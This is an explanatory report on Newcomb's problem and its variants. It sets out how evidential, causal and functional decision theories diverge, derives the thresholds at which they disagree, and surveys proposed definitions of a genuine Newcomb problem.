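# Newcomb-like Decision Problems: How Variants Are Designed to Separate Decision Theories, and Why Many Reduce to the Original

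## Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. A chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money she finds. Earlier, a Predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except which forecast the Predictor made.

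| | Opaque box full (Predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (Predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let M be the large prize, T the small sure prize, and r the ratio T/M, which is 0.001 here. One-boxing pays M or 0, and two-boxing pays M + T or T.

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton scientist Martin David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 paper that introduced it to philosophers, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner presented it to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973. So many of them wrote in that Nozick agreed to read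 and answer the letters, and his reply makes up most of Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, observe that some familiar details were added later. In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque and he gave no figure for the Predictor's accuracy. Nozick also included a rule, dropped from many retellings, that prevents the chooser from evading the prediction by tossing a coin. If the Predictor expects her to let a random event decide for her, it leaves the million-dollar box empty.

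The problem also depends on conditions that most statements of it omit, which Neal (2026) lists in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. The chooser has ample time to think after the Predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking could causally influence the forecast. She cares only about the money from this one episode, so she has no reputation to build for a later round. An extra dollar is worth the same to her at every level of wealth, though this is assumed only for convenience, since the sums could be adjusted to suit a different attitude to money. Nothing she privately knows changes how likely she thinks it is that the Predictor foresaw her act, whichever act she chooses. For example, if she notices an early leaning towards one box, she still trusts the forecast as much as before.

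### Nozick's two principles

Nozick's title refers to two respectable principles of choice, which lead to opposite choices here. Under the principle of expected utility, the chooser weighs each possible result by its probability and takes the act with the higher average. The Predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice, so she will almost certainly get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only the opaque box. By this principle, she should take only the opaque box.

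The dominance principle favors an act that does better in every state of the world. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed when she chooses. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Either way, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box but could not signal to her would know that taking both would leave her $1,000 better off, whatever the box held.

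Some of Gardner's correspondents thought they could refute the dominance argument by pointing out that the Predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick replied that people who accept the argument already expect the Predictor to have foreseen their choice. They expect to leave with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is best.

A more technical reply divides the states differently, using "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong" instead of "full" and "empty". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 if the Predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if it is right and $0 if it is wrong. Neither act is better in both states, so dominance does not favor either. The Predictor is also equally likely to be right whichever act the chooser performs. Many letter-writers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the probabilities of the states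 do not vary with the act, a condition that "full" and "empty" do not meet.

Nozick had formulated and then rejected that restriction in 1969, for a reason he repeated in Gardner's column. Suppose a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a bent for scholarship. The son is choosing between an academic career, which he would somewhat prefer, and professional baseball. If he becomes an academic, he has evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice would change only the son's estimate of who his father was. On this view, dominance applies wherever the acts do not influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about them. Most of the later literature uses the word this way, and two-boxing is then the dominant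 act.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each of the two arguments has a general theory to match it. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey had already set out in his book *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, tells the chooser to perform the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It values an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(S & A),

where the sum runs over the states S, U(S & A) is the utility of doing A when S obtains, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that she does A. Two such probabilities matter in Newcomb's problem. Call p the chooser's probability that the million is there, given that she one-boxes, and q her probability that it is there, given that she two-boxes. For a Predictor that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of chooser, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01. The values, in dollars, are then:

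- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and it would still do so with a Predictor only slightly better than chance.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one that would cause the best expected outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Stalnaker replaced the probability of a full box given one-boxing with the probability of the conditional "if the chooser were to take one box, the Predictor would have expected one-boxing". Her act has no effect on a forecast already made, so this is just the probability that the Predictor expected one-boxing, which is the same for both acts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978, distinguishing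 an act's "value", its worth as news, from its "utility", its power to bring about what the chooser wants.

Lewis gave his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981), and it avoids an awkwardness in Stalnaker's. For some conditionals, such as "if she were to toss the coin, it would land heads", there may be no fact of the matter, and then their probabilities are of no use. Lewis relied instead on what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete statement of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The expected utility of an act is

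EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A).

Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Under the first, one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 (M) and two-boxing $1,001,000 (M + T). Under the second, one-boxing would bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000 (T). Let c be the chooser's probability for the first hypothesis. One-boxing then has an expected utility of cM, and two-boxing has c(M + T) + (1 − c)T, which simplifies to cM + T. Two-boxing is better by T for every value of c, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

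CDT's formula weights outcomes by the unconditional P(K), which Lewis, quoted by Neal, called essential. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) gives EDT's figures. Consider a chooser who is almost sure that she will take both boxes and therefore sets c at 0.01. CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at $11,000. They differ on one-boxing, the act she does not expect to perform, which CDT values at $10,000 and EDT at $990,000. EDT evaluates that act by what she would learn if she performed it, while CDT holds fixed everything that her act cannot change.

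The theories still disagree when the Predictor is infallible. Some people find one-boxing plainly rational in that case, because the choice seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard Sobel's reply that a one-boxer who is certain of her million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

### Functional decision theory and its relatives

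A newer group of theories gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as CDT in the case of the man who does not know his father. The best developed is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. They regard a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. Under FDT, the chooser should decide as if she were setting that output wherever anyone runs the procedure or models it accurately.

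Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Asked for 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but someone who imagines the sum coming out differently on one calculator should not imagine the other still showing 7336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of both calculators depends on the same function. They assume that the Predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the choice by building a representation of the chooser's reasoning, so the forecast and the choice are related in the same way as the two displays. When the chooser imagines her procedure returning "two boxes", she must also imagine that the Predictor very probably foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

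In the notation used above, FDT replaces P(S | A) with P(S | do(f = A)). Here f is the chooser's decision function, and "do", a term from causal modelling, means that she supposes that f returns A and works out what follows for everything that depends on f. With a 99% accurate Predictor, this gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. These figures match EDT's, but EDT counts any correlation between act and state, while FDT counts only those that run through the decision function. A gene for scholarship does not model anyone's reasoning, so under FDT the son may become an academic.

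FDT's case for one-boxing therefore depends heavily on the assumption about the Predictor's method, which Nozick left unspecified. If the Predictor merely exploited a statistical pattern, such as a tendency of people born in one city to take both boxes, the calculator analogy would no longer apply, and FDT would have much less reason to recommend one-boxing.

FDT's immediate predecessor is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky (2010) developed in *Timeless Decision Theory* by extending causal diagrams. An ordinary diagram of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the chooser's earlier state to the forecast and to the act. Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the chooser's abstract computation, with arrows to both the forecast and the act. The choice sets the value of this node, and the value "one box" leads to a full box. *Newcomb's Problem*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong,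 groups timeless decision theory with other "logical" decision theories, on which a chooser should decide as though she were selecting the output of her own algorithm.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, argues that CDT's dependency hypotheses are too limited because they record what depends causally on the act but cannot represent the tie between a piece of reasoning and an accurate model of it. A causal decision theorist can grant that this tie exists but deny that it matters, because the money in front of her stays where it is whatever her procedure returns. The two sides disagree about what a chooser should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, and neither can use Newcomb's problem alone to show on neutral grounds that the other is wrong.

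A policy specifies an act for each possible observation. Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before any observation, even if a later observation makes another act look better. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares count it among the forerunners of FDT. In the standard problem, the chooser sees nothing that bears on the forecast, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and an updateless chooser takes one box if she expects the Predictor to have anticipated her policy. The difference between acts and policies begins to matter when she can observe something connected with the forecast.

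### A lasting division

Nozick remarked in 1969, as quoted in Slate, that people divide almost evenly over the problem. He favoured two-boxing, but of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 were for one box and 37 for two. Most of the rest judged the set-up impossible or contradictory.

Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest survey of the profession, 39.03% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31.19% one-boxing, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The shares total more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) The question drew 1,071 answers, while another 714 respondents skipped it or said they did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favour two-boxing much more strongly, by 73% to 21%, according to a breakdown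 by field, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. But that group has only 48 members, and the figures don't establish whether knowing the arguments leads people to two-boxing or whether people already drawn to causal reasoning go into the field.

More than half a century of argument over the original case has not settled the dispute, which is a large part of why theorists looked for other cases. People who already accept CDT see the one-boxer's million as a reward for irrationality, while those who accept EDT see the two-boxer's empty box as proof of a bad theory. To make progress, theorists need a case where a theory's advice looks wrong even to people who like the theory. Nozick's man with the uncertain father was an early attempt to embarrass one-boxers with such a case, and Nozick challenged them to name the difference that makes dominance binding for the son but not for someone facing two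 boxes. He also saw the limits of the method. He wrote in Gardner's column that anyone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one has to explain why one is clearer, and that the explanation must not itself be a reason for deciding them differently.

Later writers disagreed about whether the cases match. Gibbard and Harper held that a story about King Solomon, of the same type as Nozick's, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky argued from CDT's own premises that it does not. A causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the Predictor makes its forecast, if she could, because her resolution would cause the Predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself against an act that merely indicates a gene she already has.

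## What a problem needs to divide two theories, and when two problems are the same

Without a test of when two problems are the same, it is hard to tell whether the Solomon story has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The test has to begin with what makes theories disagree, because a difference between two stories matters only if it affects how some theory evaluates them. EDT and CDT are the easiest pair to start with because both have exact formulas.

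### Why EDT and CDT need evidence without influence

The two formulas, written in terms of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, differ only in their weights, which are P(K) for CDT and P(K | A) for EDT. If no act would tell the chooser anything about which dependency hypothesis is true, then P(K | A) equals P(K) for every K and every A, so the theories agree on the value of every act and recommend the same one. A problem can therefore separate EDT from CDT only if at least one act is evidence about the dependency hypotheses. No act can influence which of these hypotheses is true, because each one already specifies everything that the acts would bring about. Every problem that separates the two theories must therefore contain evidence without causal influence. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Gallow notes the same agreement for states outside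 the chooser's influence.

A correlation between the act and the prize is not enough to divide the two theories. Suppose a machine watches the chooser take one box or two and only then fills the opaque box, with a 1% chance of misreading her. If it will read her correctly, one-boxing yields M and two-boxing yields T. If it will misread her, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields M + T. Her choice is no evidence about whether the machine will misread her, so both theories value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Gardner's correspondents, who wanted to divide the states into "right" and "wrong", would have been correct about this machine.

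Huw Price and Yang Liu, whose essay Gallow reviews, interpret Newcomb's problem itself in a similar way. They argue that the chooser should regard her decision as causing the Predictor's earlier forecast. On that interpretation, EDT and CDT agree.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Evidence without influence may be too weak to change EDT's ranking of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, one can calculate how strong it has to be. The small prize T comes on top of whatever the opaque box holds, so in terms of p and q, the chooser's probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing, EDT's values are:

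- one-boxing: pM
- two-boxing: q(M + T) + (1 − q)T = qM + T

EDT therefore prefers one-boxing exactly when

(p − q)M > T,

or, dividing by M, when p − q is greater than r. The left-hand side measures how much better the news is if she one-boxes, and the right-hand side is what she gives up to get that news. CDT prefers two-boxing by T whatever p and q may be. With the usual sums, the theories disagree as soon as p exceeds q by more than 0.001.

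The condition makes Newcomb's problem easy to recognise in versions without boxes. In Gallow's retelling, an evil genius has given the chooser a cheque in a sealed envelope, and she can either pay the genius £1,000 or keep her money. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted that she would pay and for £1,000 otherwise. Whichever she does, she is 60% sure that the genius predicted it, and she values every pound equally. Paying leaves her with £999,000 or nothing, and refusing leaves her with £1,000,000 or £1,000. This is Newcomb's table with M = £999,000 and T = £1,000. Since p − q is 0.2, (p − q)M is £199,800, which exceeds T, so EDT recommends paying, while CDT recommends refusing.

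A medical example in Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, has no Predictor at all. A parasite causes serious symptoms in some people and also makes its hosts more likely to adore cats. Adoring cats gives a small pleasure, s, and the symptoms bring a large loss, B. Altair shows that EDT recommends adoring cats if and only if

s/B > P(N | C) − P(N | ¬C),

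where N means having the symptoms and C means adoring cats. If freedom from symptoms is the large prize and the pleasure of cats is the small one, then s/B is r and the right-hand side is p − q. So EDT advises against cats when p − q exceeds r, just as it advises against taking both boxes. CDT recommends adoring cats whatever the numbers.

There is a general reason for this. Take any problem with two acts, A and B, and two states that the acts don't influence, and let B be dominant. B then pays a bonus over A in each state, T₁ in state 1 and T₂ in state 2. Let M be the amount by which A pays more in state 1 than in state 2, and let p and q be the probabilities of state 1 given A and given B. The same algebra shows that EDT prefers A exactly when

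(p − q)M > qT₁ + (1 − q)T₂.

The right-hand side is the average bonus that the chooser would expect if she did B. CDT always recommends B, so the theories disagree only when the dominated act is good enough news about a valuable state to outweigh the bonus. This is the conflict in Newcomb's problem. A new story can replace the Predictor with a parasite or an election and use any numbers, but as long as one act is dominant, any disagreement between EDT and CDT will take this form. Adding states makes the sums longer but doesn't change the comparison. A different kind of conflict requires a problem with no dominant act, such as one where each choice is evidence that the other would have been better.

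### Equivalence relative to a theory

The parasite story differs from Newcomb's problem, but whether the differences matter depends on the theory. By this report's own definition, two decision problems are equivalent for a theory if we can pair off their acts, states and observations, and rescale their payoffs, so that the problems match in everything the theory takes into account.

Rescaling means multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each, which never changes the order of two expected values. If every penny is worth the same to the chooser, a problem with £10 in place of the million and a penny in place of the thousand is the original on a smaller scale. When two problems are equivalent for a theory, the theory must recommend corresponding acts in both, but it can also recommend corresponding acts in problems that are not equivalent. For example,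 EDT recommends one-boxing whether the Predictor is 90% or 99% accurate, but these are different problems for EDT because p and q differ.

EDT's recommendations depend only on the payoffs and the probabilities of the states given each act. Newcomb's problem is therefore equivalent, under EDT, to the case where the machine fills the box after watching the choice, because the payoffs, p and q are the same in both.

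CDT uses the payoffs, the causal structure and the chooser's unconditional probabilities for the dependency hypotheses. The watching machine is a different problem for CDT because the act now influences what is in the box. But for CDT, a chooser who thinks it 50% likely that the Predictor filled the box is in the same position as one who knows that a coin toss decided whether it was filled.

For FDT, it also matters where the chooser's decision procedure is run or modeled. One Predictor might model her reasoning while another tests her for a gene she knows nothing about. If they are equally accurate and the other probabilities match, the two problems are equivalent for EDT and CDT, but not for FDT. For theories that evaluate policies, it also matters what the chooser observes before choosing and what she might have observed instead.

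By this definition, Solomon's problem with suitable numbers is equivalent to Newcomb's for both EDT and CDT, so Gibbard and Harper were right about those theories. It is not equivalent for timeless decision theory, which, according to Yudkowsky, one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but gives the causal answer in Solomon's. Yudkowsky's argument from CDT's own premises was about whether a chooser would want to bind herself in advance, which is a separate decision, made when her act could still influence the forecast. The two situations can differ for CDT at that earlier time and still present the same problem once the boxes are full or empty.

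### Drawing the differences

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows these differences on one kind of diagram. An ordinary causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision D, the prediction P and the payoff U, with arrows from D and P to U. A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever governs each variable. The chooser's decision rule, D̃, governs D, and the Predictor's way of forecasting, P̃, governs P. An arrow runs from D̃ to P̃ because the forecast depends on what kind of chooser the Predictor faces. The decision rule therefore influences both the decision and the prediction, and neither of those influences the other.

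Each theory corresponds to a different calculation on this graph, where Obs stands for what the chooser has observed:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Under EDT, supposing that she takes one box gives the chooser evidence about her decision rule, and therefore about the Predictor's mechanism, the prediction and the payoff. The "do" in CDT's formula cuts the arrow from the rule (D̃) to the decision (D), so supposing an act gives her no evidence about the rule or the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule itself, from which arrows lead to both the decision and the prediction.

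FDT's formula also differs from CDT's in leaving out the observations, a property MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. FDT relies on a logical notion of causation, whereas CDT relies on a physical one. They illustrate this contrast with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their example, the chooser plays against a twin with identical source code. Physically changing how her own copy of the code compiles would not affect the twin's behaviour, but FDT has her imagine changing how the code compiles wherever it exists, which would.

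A decision theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and either updateless or not, which makes six theories. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each recommends in three problems. Newcomb's problem separates ordinary CDT, which two-boxes, from the other five. A version with transparent boxes separates the three updateless theories, which one-box, from the three that update on what they see in the boxes. The game against a twin separates the two causal theories, which defect, from the other four, which cooperate.

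None of these problems separates updateless EDT from FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Whether FDT differs from updateless EDT in practice therefore depends heavily on how seriously one takes those few problems.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) identifies what sets that class apart. He describes each problem with equations that specify how each variable depends on those that influence it, and he includes a variable for the chooser's decision theory. In his graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from this variable to the prediction, because the Predictor may detect signs of how someone decides, such as eye movements or neural activity. His graph of the smoking lesion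 has no direct arrow from the decision theory to cancer. The formulas for EDT and CDT do not account separately for such an arrow, but in FDT something very similar is decisive.

Finding out whether two problems are equivalent is much harder for FDT than for its rivals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an EDT chooser could get the probabilities she needs by watching similar people face the same decision. A CDT chooser would need a randomised experiment that assigned acts in a way the Predictor could not have foreseen. They know of no way, even in principle, to get the probabilities FDT needs, because nobody has a formal theory of logical causation. Until someone supplies one, we will have to rely partly on judgement to decide whether a Predictor's method depends on the chooser's procedure in the way FDT requires.

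### A method of design

A designer can build a new problem by starting with one on which two theories agree, then changing a feature that only one of them takes into account and holding everything else fixed. The other theory must still recommend the same act. If the change alters the first theory's recommendation, the two now disagree, and the designer knows which feature caused the disagreement.

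| Theories | Starting point, where they agree | Feature to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | A machine fills the box after watching the choice; both one-box | Whether the act influences the contents | If a Predictor fills the box beforehand, CDT two-boxes |
| EDT and FDT | The Predictor models the chooser's reasoning; both one-box | Whether the correlation runs through the decision procedure | If the Predictor goes by a hidden gene, FDT two-boxes |
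| CDT and FDT | The Predictor goes by a hidden gene; both two-box | Whether anyone models the decision procedure | If the Predictor models it, FDT one-boxes |
| EDT and updateless EDT | The chooser cannot see into the opaque box; both one-box | What the chooser observes before choosing | If she sees that the box is full, EDT two-boxes |
| Updateless CDT and FDT | The Predictor examines the chooser; both one-box | Whether the dependence on the decision rule is physical or only logical | Against a twin with the same code, updateless CDT defects and FDT cooperates |

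Holding everything else fixed can be difficult. To separate EDT from FDT, a designer has to replace the model of the chooser's reasoning with a gene while keeping p and q unchanged. If the chooser had seen the results of her own genetic test, she would learn nothing more about the gene from her act, so p and q would be equal and EDT would recommend two boxes too. Such stories therefore need a cause that the chooser cannot detect, which is why Nozick's son must not know which man is his father.

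Nozick's story also changed more than one thing, replacing the Predictor with a gene and the million dollars with an early death. Someone who one-boxes but would still let the son become an academic may be responding to either change.

### What counts as a genuine Newcomb problem

Philosophers have also tried to say directly what a problem must contain to count as Newcomb's. José Luis Bermúdez gave five conditions in the 2018 collection, and the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, reproduces them. In words, for acts A and B and states S1 and S2, they are:

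1. B pays more than A in each state.
2. A pays more in S1 than B does in S2.
3. Neither act influences which state obtains.
4. S1 is probabilistically dependent on A, and S2 on B.
5. EDT recommends A, and CDT recommends B.

The list is longer than necessary. Given conditions 1, 3 and 5, the inequality for dominant acts shows that A must be evidence for the state in which A's payoff is higher. If we call that state S1, condition 4 follows. Condition 2 also follows, because if A's payoff in S1 were no higher than B's in S2, B's payoff would be at least that high in both states, and EDT could not recommend A.

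Condition 5 makes a conflict between the theories part of the definition, which lets Bermúdez argue that the problem never arises in real life. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez thinks a realistic chooser can obtain all the readily available information about the forecast before she acts. She then learns nothing new from her act, so EDT and CDT agree by the coincidence result. Bermúdez also insists, in a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, that the conflict must be apparent to the chooser herself. She has to know her own probabilities and preferences, so a defender of the problem cannot easily appeal to motives hidden from her.

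James Joyce's five conditions, from the same collection, are more about how the Predictor works. The chooser must be certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was in a matching brain state earlier, and she must believe that the forecast correlates with that brain state. The other three, which Neal matches with his own, require that nobody can change the contents of the boxes later, that the Predictor's accuracy is known and holds up against anything else the chooser knows, and that she is free to reconsider.

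Joyce's conditions also imply that EDT and CDT conflict, according to Gallow, but they exclude some cases that Bermúdez's would admit. Suppose the chooser thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody can predict her, and that the Predictor is otherwise 99% accurate. She doesn't face Newcomb's problem by Joyce's definition, since she is not certain of the link between brain state and act. Yet p − q is 0.49, far above the 0.001 needed for EDT and CDT to disagree.

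Neal thinks the reference to brain states is too restrictive, and that brain states alone aren't enough for reliable prediction. His Predictor may also use a person's age, birthplace or grades, and may examine the person physically if the examination has no more than mundane effects on how they think. Several of his thirteen conditions are needed only because he describes a procedure that someone could carry out. The participants must include some who one-box, some who two-box, and some who are inclined to think carefully. They must be free to change their minds in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require indeterminism. Joyce allows the Predictor's accuracy to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal usually assumes it is the same for both, but accepts small differences because no real procedure could make it exactly equal. These differences change the problem slightly, but EDT's recommendation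 stays the same as long as p − q is well above r.

Neal regards Bermúdez's conditions as compatible with his own, so the two disagree about whether anything satisfies them. Bermúdez ended his essay by challenging defenders of the problem to describe a case in full and explain how a rational chooser could acquire the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal responds with Predictors that exploit statistical patterns and are good but far from perfect.

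A stricter requirement, which thiagovscoelho takes from Terence Horgan, would rule out even these cases. The chooser must know that she will very probably act as predicted, and this knowledge must not depend on evidence about which act she will perform. The blog post argues that nobody could have such knowledge. If she inferred the match from knowing both the forecast and her act, her knowledge would depend on the act. She could instead rely on a mechanism that links the two, but the post argues that one strong enough to guarantee the match would leave her no real choice.

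EDT needs less than the argument assumes. A long record of correct forecasts for both kinds of chooser is evidence about p and q, but not about which kind the chooser is. Even a difference of 0.002 between p and q would be enough for a conflict, so to rule one out, thiagovscoelho would have to show that the record loses practically all its evidential force once she starts to deliberate.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

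Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, take the more radical view that the story doesn't describe a single problem. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, each with a unique correct answer.

Let y be the player's choice and g the Predictor's forecast. There are two ways to factor their joint probability. A player whom Wolpert and Benford call Fearful uses P(g | y)P(y). The Predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, and the player controls only P(y), so one-boxing is best. A player they call Realist uses P(y | g)P(g). The Predictor fixes how likely each forecast is, and the player chooses independently of the forecast, so two-boxing is best.

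Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games cannot be combined. Let α be the probability that the forecast is correct given either choice, with α greater than ½, and let z be the probability of two-boxing. If the forecast was "two boxes", the odds of two-boxing against one-boxing are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). If it was "one box", they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). Realist's choice is independent of the forecast, so these odds must be equal. For any z strictly between 0 and 1, that requires α² = (1 − α)², so α = ½, which contradicts the assumption. Realist can therefore face such a Predictor only if z is 0 or 1. The proof works for any accuracy above chance, so Wolpert and Benford conclude that the Predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. They think the original question is not properly posed until someone specifies which game the chooser is playing.

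The proof is correct, but two-boxers don't need the independence it rules out. Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the Predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A forecast can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally, and CDT requires only that it not depend causally. Both recommendations can therefore come from a single joint distribution, because EDT weights the outcomes by its conditional probabilities and CDT by its unconditional ones.

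Reuben Stern, another contributor to the 2018 collection, also traced the dispute to a difference in how people describe the situation. He suggested that EDT and CDT differ over the nature of choice, specifically over whether a Predictor can foresee a deliberate choice. Gallow objects that only EDT's recommendation depends on this, because under CDT the chooser should keep her £1,000 whether or not the genius could have predicted her choice.

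Wolpert and Benford deliberately leave causation out of their analysis. Their mathematics therefore stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, or even if the Predictor just observes what the chooser does. They conclude that the paradox has nothing to do with the order of events. For EDT, the reversed version is equivalent to the original, provided that the payoffs and probabilities stay the same. But if the Predictor fills the box after observing the choice, the chooser's act influences what she finds there, so CDT recommends taking one box.

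## Predictors that make mistakes

The simplest way to alter Newcomb's problem is to make the Predictor less reliable. EDT and CDT disagree whenever p − q exceeds r, so they still disagree when the Predictor makes a great many mistakes. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated how many mistakes the Predictor can make before the two theories agree.

### Lewis's threshold

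If the chooser one-boxes, the Predictor is right when the box is full, which has probability p. If she two-boxes, it is right when the box is empty, which has probability 1 − q. Lewis took the average of these two figures, (1 + p − q)/2, and called it the "average estimated reliability". Adding 1 to both sides of the condition p − q > r and then halving them gives

(1 + p − q)/2 > (1 + r)/2.

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the choice, if the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Lewis would have taken both boxes however reliable the Predictor was, but he pointed out that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree even when the Predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

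EDT's recommendation depends only on the average of the Predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers. Suppose the Predictor recognises every one-boxer but only 0.2% of two-boxers, for an average of 0.501. The opaque box is then full for every one-boxer and for 99.8% of two-boxers, so EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $999,000. It recommends one-boxing even though the Predictor is wrong about nearly every two-boxer.

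If the Predictor has the same accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers, the expected value under EDT is RM for one-boxing and (1 − R)M + T for two-boxing.

| Accuracy R | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | Either |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | One box, by $199,000 |
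| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box, by $799,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $999,000 |

CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000 in every row. When the predictor's accuracy is below 0.5, the theories agree, because two-boxing then gains an extra $1,000 and is also evidence that the opaque box is full.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about people, and points out that philosophers often discuss the problem with a Predictor that is 90% accurate. EDT doesn't support Nozick's guess either. Someone who values every dollar equally and takes one box when the Predictor is 99% accurate, but both at 60%, is following neither EDT nor CDT.

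The threshold rises with the small prize. The Predictor's accuracy must exceed 0.55 if T is $100,000, 0.75 if T is $500,000, and 0.95 if T is $900,000. When T equals M, the threshold is 1, which no Predictor can exceed, so EDT does not prefer one box even if the Predictor is infallible.

### A Predictor that sometimes tosses a coin

Suppose the Predictor reads the chooser correctly with probability e, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to settle its forecast. Then

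- p = e + (1 − e)/2
- q = (1 − e)/2

and p − q is simply e. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box as soon as e exceeds 0.001. A Predictor that reads two choosers in a thousand and guesses about the other 998 is right 50.1% of the time, and EDT values one-boxing at $501,000 against $500,000 for two-boxing. A biased coin would change p and q by the same amount and leave the difference between them at e.

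This problem is a mixture of two simpler ones. With probability e the chooser faces an infallible Predictor, and one-boxing is better news by M − T. With probability 1 − e she faces a Predictor that guesses by tossing a coin, and one-boxing costs her T. The average advantage of one-boxing is e(M − T) − (1 − e)T, or eM − T, which is positive exactly when e exceeds r. Errors therefore change only the numbers, and the chooser still weighs good news about the large prize against a certain gain of T. When e falls below r, the news is too weak to outweigh that gain, and the theories agree on two-boxing.

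FDT gives the same figures as EDT here if the Predictor works by modelling the chooser's reasoning, since the coin weakens but does not remove the prediction's dependence on her decision procedure. Lewis thought that one might still legitimately call a case below the threshold a version of Newcomb's problem, though he also called it a "non-problem". Bermúdez's definition excludes such a case because it requires EDT and CDT to conflict.

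### Why a good record may not be enough

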